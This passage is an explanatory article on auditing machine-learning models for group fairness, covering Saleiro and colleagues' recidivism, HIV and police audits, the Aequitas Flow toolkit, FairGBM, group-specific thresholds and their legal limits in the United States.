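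Recall was very low for every group because more than 18,000 people returned and there were only 150 places. For white people it was 0.66%, which by the 2018 numbers is only about a dozen correct selections. Two or three more or fewer would change that recall by about a fifth, so comparisons with white people are unreliable.

Using a different cut-off for each group equalised recall and reduced the share of correct selections from 72.7% to 70.7%, or about three people in 150. The new list also included fewer Black people than the original. The researchers therefore offered officials another option, which set recall in proportion to each group's prevalence and directed more help to groups with higher rates of return.

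### The HIV audit

The second project predicted which patients at an HIV clinic would drop out of care. The clinic had records of about 1,600 patients from 2008 to 2016 and could offer extra support to about 10% of them. Roughly 10% of appointments had no follow-up, so a perfect model could have brought FOR close to zero, which makes FOR much more informative here than in Los Angeles.

Saleiro and colleagues compared their model with rules meant to imitate a clinician's judgement. The model was 20% to 50% better at identifying patients who would drop out, and had a lower false omission rate for all four groups with published figures.

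| Group | FOR, expert rules | FOR, model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| White patients | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| African American patients | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The model missed fewer men and fewer women than the expert rules did, which is a benefit, but the disparity between the sexes was about 1.56 under both methods. It therefore did not make outcomes more equal between the sexes, although Saleiro and colleagues conclude that it was less biased for both. The racial gap did narrow. White patients had 1.39 times the FOR of African American patients under the expert rules and 1.19 times under the model, which changed the result from a fail to a pass at τ = 0.8. The model also had a relatively high FNR for patients aged 18 to 25, a high-risk group in that city.

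### The police audit

The third model predicted which police officers would have an adverse interaction with the public in the next year, so that the department could offer them training or counselling. It used 15 years of records and flagged the 10% of officers at highest risk. Compared with the department's existing system, it found 10% to 15% more of the high-risk officers and reduced false positives by 40%. The department began testing it in 2016 and put it into use in November 2017.

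Here Saleiro and colleagues examined both kinds of error, using FDR and FOR. The model wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, African American officers. It also missed slightly more high-risk officers who were female, divorced or African American, or whose race was unknown. The discussion doesn't give the rates.

The selection rates by age and race in the police audit section cannot be correct. The section gives rates of 0.06% for young people and 0.055% for African Americans, the same figures as in the recidivism audit. A model that flags 10% of officers would have much higher rates, and the police audit covered gender, race and marital status, not age. The passage was apparently copied by mistake.

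### Were the models fairer than existing practice?

Saleiro and colleagues conclude that many of the models were biased, but that in most cases the alternatives in use were much more biased. The evidence for greater accuracy is good in all three projects. The evidence for greater fairness is much thinner:

- In the recidivism project, they report that the city's method was more biased on both FOR and FDR, but omit the detailed results for lack of space. Since that method also chose 150 people, its FOR disparity between African Americans and white people could not have been much above 1.7, compared with 1.6 for the model. The difference in FDR could be larger, but without the figures readers cannot check it.
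- In the HIV project, the published rates show a smaller racial disparity and an unchanged disparity between men and women.
- In the police project, they compare the accuracy of the two systems but not their bias.

The same centre built the models, wrote the auditing software and judged the results. To its credit, it published findings that reflected badly on its own models, but the comparison with existing practice still needs an outside check. An agency deciding whether to replace its current method should ask for the same metrics for both methods, along with the number of people behind each rate. Ghani's slides on a later diabetes-screening project, with 205,485 patients in the test data, come closer to providing this. They chart each group's FOR under the provider's current practice and three alternative models, including one chosen for racial fairness.

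## How Aequitas Flow trains and compares fairer models

Comparing current practice with several alternative models, as Ghani did for diabetes screening, takes much more work than an audit. Aequitas Flow automates much of that work, which includes training the alternatives, applying methods that reduce bias and measuring every model in the same way.

### What the other toolkits lacked

Jesus and colleagues criticized the most popular packages for reducing bias, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), for lacking a complete pipeline for experiments. Users needed other software to split their data and tune their models. Methods of the same kind could also need different code. For example, AIF360's DisparateImpactRemover lacks most of the functions of its parent class, so a user can't simply swap it for another method. Jesus and colleagues cite a 2021 study of open-source fairness toolkits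 by Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jat Singh as evidence of such gaps, and argue that the gaps have made studies of bias mitigation scarce and narrow.

Jesus and colleagues also compared the packages in a table, where Flow gets full marks in ten of eleven rows. The exception is regression (predicting a number such as a cost), which AIF360 and Fairlearn support and Flow does not. Some of the other ratings are debatable. For example, the table shows AIF360 as only partly supporting methods that act during training, although AIF360's documentation lists seven such algorithms and Flow's readme has two entries. Flow's clearest advantages are its automatic search for good settings and its side-by-side comparison of methods.

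### One experiment from start to finish

An experiment starts with a configuration file or a Python dictionary that specifies the datasets, the methods and the search settings. A simplified version for beginners needs only a table with a label, a sensitive attribute and the variables the model may use.

Flow then loads the data and splits them into three parts. It trains models on the first part, compares them on the second (the validation data) and keeps the third for a final test. The split can be random or follow a column in the table, such as the month. The choice matters when behaviour changes over time. In *FairGBM*, Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) studied applications for bank accounts, where fraudsters keep changing their tactics. They trained on six months of data, chose models on the seventh and tested them on the eighth, because a random split would have made the results look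 too good.

Users can use their own data or choose from eleven datasets. Six are synthetic bank account fraud datasets, which Feedzai Research publishes for testing models. The other five come from Folktables, a collection based on the 2018 American Community Survey. Its tasks include predicting whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 and whether someone has public health insurance.

The methods fall into three groups. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing methods change how the model learns, and post-processing methods adjust the finished scores. Jesus and colleagues count 15 methods but don't list them. Saleiro and colleagues list ten in the current readme: six pre-processing, two in-processing and two post-processing. One of these entries covers two Fairlearn algorithms, and counting those separately gives eleven. The other four are probably ordinary classifiers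 with no fairness component, because Jesus and colleagues count these as methods too.

Each method has hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of decision trees. Flow uses Optuna, an open-source search library, to try different combinations. The simplified version has four sizes: "test" trains one model per method, "small" 10, "medium" 50 and "large" 100. The Aequitas audit then calculates the performance and disparities of every model.

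Flow offers two plots of the results. The first shows each model as a point, with performance on one axis and fairness on the other, and marks the Pareto frontier. These are the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Flow also highlights the model with the best overall trade-off, which depends on a weight called α:

combined score = α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

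Suppose one model finds 60% of fraud with a fairness score of 90%, and another finds 66% with a fairness score of 80%. At α = 0.5, the first model has the higher combined score, 75% to 73%, but at α = 0.75 the second does, 69.5% to 67.5%. Because α can change which model ranks first, an agency should choose it before seeing the plot, just as it should choose the metric and threshold for an audit in advance.

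The second plot compares whole methods across all values of α and gives each a confidence interval. Cruz and colleagues made similar plots by repeatedly drawing 20 of the 100 models they had trained with each method and recording the best one. Intervals made this way measure how much a result depends on which settings the search happened to try. They don't measure the uncertainty from having few people in a group, so even when an interval is narrow, small groups can make the results unreliable, as in an ordinary audit.

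### Prevalence sampling

Prevalence sampling changes the training data so that each group has the same share of people with label 1. In the example of groups A and B, prevalence is 10% in A and 20% in B. Flow could undersample A by randomly dropping 500 of its 900 people with label 0, leaving 400 with label 0 and 100 with label 1. Or it could oversample A by adding 125 copies of randomly chosen people with label 1. Prevalence in A would be 20% either way. The validation and test data should keep their original proportions because they represent the people the model will be used on.

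A model trained on the new sample can no longer learn to treat membership in B alone as a sign of label 1. But if the original difference was real, the model will overestimate risk in A. It will then tend to select more people from A and fewer from B, which could hurt B if selection brings help.

### FairGBM

FairGBM is Feedzai's own in-processing method. It extends LightGBM, a popular program that builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. LightGBM minimises a prediction loss, written L. FairGBM minimises the same loss under a constraint, for example that no group's false positive rate (FPR) may be more than one percentage point below the highest group's. It combines the two aims in one expression:

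L + λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + …

Each c measures how far one group's gap exceeds the tolerance, and each λ is a penalty weight that changes during training.

The difficulty is that an error rate changes in steps. With a cut-off of 0.5, a person with label 0 counts as no false positive at a score of 0.35 or 0.45, and as one full false positive at 0.55. LightGBM learns by working out which small changes in the scores would reduce the loss, but most small changes have no effect on the FPR at all. Cruz and colleagues therefore replace each person's 0 or 1 with a smooth quantity:

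log(1 + eᶠ)

where f is the model's score expressed as log-odds. A person with label 0 contributes 0.13 at a score of 12%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.13 at 88%, so lowering a mistaken score always helps a little.

This substitute is an approximation, and a model could improve it without improving the real FPR, so FairGBM uses both. In each round of training, it adds a tree that reduces the loss plus the smooth penalties, then measures the real gaps between groups. It raises λ for any gap above the tolerance, so that the next tree gives fairness more weight, and otherwise lowers λ, though never below zero.

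Three details affect how a user should read the result:

- FairGBM limits the difference between two rates, while the Aequitas audit uses their ratio. FPRs of 3% and 4% satisfy FairGBM's default tolerance of one point, but the disparity is 1.33, which fails the audit at τ = 0.8.
- By default, the constraint applies at a cut-off of 0.5 and probably won't hold at others. Top-k selection usually has a different cut-off. Cruz and colleagues deal with this by adding a target for the overall FPR, which shifts the scores so that 0.5 becomes the right cut-off.
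- The penalty lowers the scores of people with label 0 in the worst-off group, but it also raises the scores of people with label 0 in the other groups. Part of the improvement in equality can therefore come from making more mistakes about people the model had treated well.

### Group-specific thresholds

Post-processing leaves the model alone and gives each group its own cut-off. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, describe a simple procedure for equalising recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, when the number of places is fixed:

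1. Rank the people in each group by score, using past data with known labels.
2. Beside each person, write the recall the group would have if selection stopped there.
3. Merge the groups into one list, ordered by these recall figures, and take the first k people.
4. Count how many come from each group, and select the same numbers from the next set of people.

Reusing the numbers rather than the cut-off scores keeps the total at k even if scores drift over time. Flow's version, called Balanced Group Threshold, can equalise other rates, including FPR, while meeting an overall target such as selecting 10% of people. Fairlearn also has a tool for setting thresholds by group.

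Thresholds can equalise whichever rate the user chooses, so choosing a poor metric does harm. The table compares the original model's results for groups A and B with one plausible result of equalising FPR and one of equalising recall, with 150 people selected in each case.

| | Original model | Equal FPR | Equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: correct and wrong selections | 50 and 25 | 60 and 38 | 47 and 22 |
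| Group B: correct and wrong selections | 45 and 30 | 35 and 17 | 48 and 33 |
| Share of selections that are correct | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| FPR disparity | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| FNR disparity | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| FOR disparity | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Equalising FPR moves 23 places from B to A. If selection leads to a fine, B benefits because 13 fewer of its members are wrongly fined, although 13 more members of A are. If selection brings help, ten people in B who needed it lose their places, leaving the group the correction was meant to protect worse off. The share of correct selections is 63% in all three cases, so a user who checked only accuracy and FPR would conclude that the correction had completely succeeded.

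### How well the methods work

The main evidence on group thresholds comes from Ghani's research group at Carnegie Mellon, and it predates Flow. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested methods of all three kinds on four problems:

- choosing 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health outreach before they returned to jail
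- choosing 500 residential properties in San Jose, California, for safety inspections
- choosing 10,000 pupils in El Salvador for help to stay in school
- choosing 1,000 school fundraising requests for advice, using public data from the charity DonorsChoose

Under the Fairness Tree, recall was the appropriate metric for all four problems. Models chosen only for accuracy had disparities of 30% to 100%. Removing the sensitive attribute from the data helped somewhat in the two education problems, had no effect on housing and made the jail model slightly less fair. Most other methods helped only moderately or only in some settings. Only separate thresholds for each group consistently removed the disparities, with no appreciable loss of accuracy.

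One of their less successful approaches was to train many models and pick a fairer one, which generally reduced precision (the share of selections that are correct) considerably. Running Flow only to pick a point from the Pareto plot is much the same approach. The plot will be more useful if it includes some models with corrected thresholds.

Rodolfa and colleagues looked more closely at how adjusting thresholds affected precision on the same four problems. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point on any of them, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In Johnson County, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the adjustment made it nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied much more. The researchers also tried a different model for each group, which worked worse for small groups, probably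 because a model can look good on a few people by luck.

They suggest that accuracy falls only slightly because, when a programme can help only a few people, there are many people in need just above and just below the cut-off, so moving places between groups replaces one correct selection with another. If that is right, thresholds could reduce accuracy more in a programme that selects a large share of the population, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. All four problems involved limited places and equal recall, so these studies provide little evidence about programmes that punish people.

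Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on a problem of that kind. Their data covered more than 500,000 applications to open accounts at a large European bank, of which about 1% were fraudulent. The bank allowed at most 5% of honest applicants to be blocked, and the researchers wanted similar FPRs for applicants under 50 and applicants 50 or over. With α = 0.75, FairGBM caught 65.9% of fraud and had a fairness score of 87.5%, where 100% means equal FPRs. Ordinary LightGBM caught 61.1% and scored 66.6%. Fairlearn's grid search produced almost equal FPRs but caught only 23.7% of fraud.

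FairGBM's lead in catching fraud comes partly from the choice of α, because the researchers also selected the LightGBM models partly for fairness. At α = 0.95, LightGBM caught 67.3% of fraud and FairGBM 66.6%, a difference that was not significant, but FairGBM scored 80% for fairness and LightGBM only 36%. On the census income task, FairGBM scored 99.3% for fairness, compared with 93.8% for the best Fairlearn method, with almost the same accuracy and a tenth of the training time. It was the best method on one of the other four census tasks and tied with Fairlearn methods on three. All the researchers worked at Feedzai, so an independent test on other data would be valuable.

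Neither Cruz and colleagues nor Lamba and colleagues compared FairGBM with group thresholds. Cruz and colleagues describe post-processing as potentially "highly sub-optimal" and left it out of their tests, while Lamba and colleagues ran their tests before FairGBM existed. Flow can run both methods on the same data. In the Flow paper, Jesus and colleagues plot LightGBM, FairGBM, two kinds of sampling and thresholds on bank account fraud data, but only to show what the plots look like. They report no benchmark results and don't say which method is best.

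### The legal problem with group thresholds

Group thresholds can give two people with the same score different decisions because they belong to different groups. In the United States, this can be illegal discrimination. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose hiring test fails the four-fifths rule therefore can't fix it by using Flow to set different thresholds by race or sex. Public agencies also face a constitutional limit, because courts let them classify people by race only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means.

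The legal risk depends on the attribute. Lamba and colleagues used race in Johnson County, but they used neighbourhood income in San Jose and school poverty for the fundraising requests, which raise fewer legal difficulties than race. Rodolfa and colleagues leave the legal implications of their method to future work. An agency should get legal advice before it adopts group thresholds, however small the loss of accuracy.

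FairGBM needs the sensitive attribute for training but not for predictions, according to the readme for Feedzai's *FairGBM*. This reduces the legal risk, because the same cut-off can apply to everyone and an agency doesn't have to ask each new applicant's race or age. A court could still object that the developers used the attribute to shape the model.

### Use by Feedzai and other companies

It is unclear whether Feedzai uses FairGBM or Flow in its products. The company developed FairGBM with a real bank's data, but Feedzai Research's list of open-source packages does not mention any commercial use of either tool. Feedzai calls FairGBM a research project, warns that its default settings are less robust than LightGBM's, and supports it only on Linux.

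In the readme, the company also asks anyone who wants to use FairGBM commercially to contact it. These terms are separate from Aequitas's MIT licence, so a business should check them before deploying a model trained with FairGBM.
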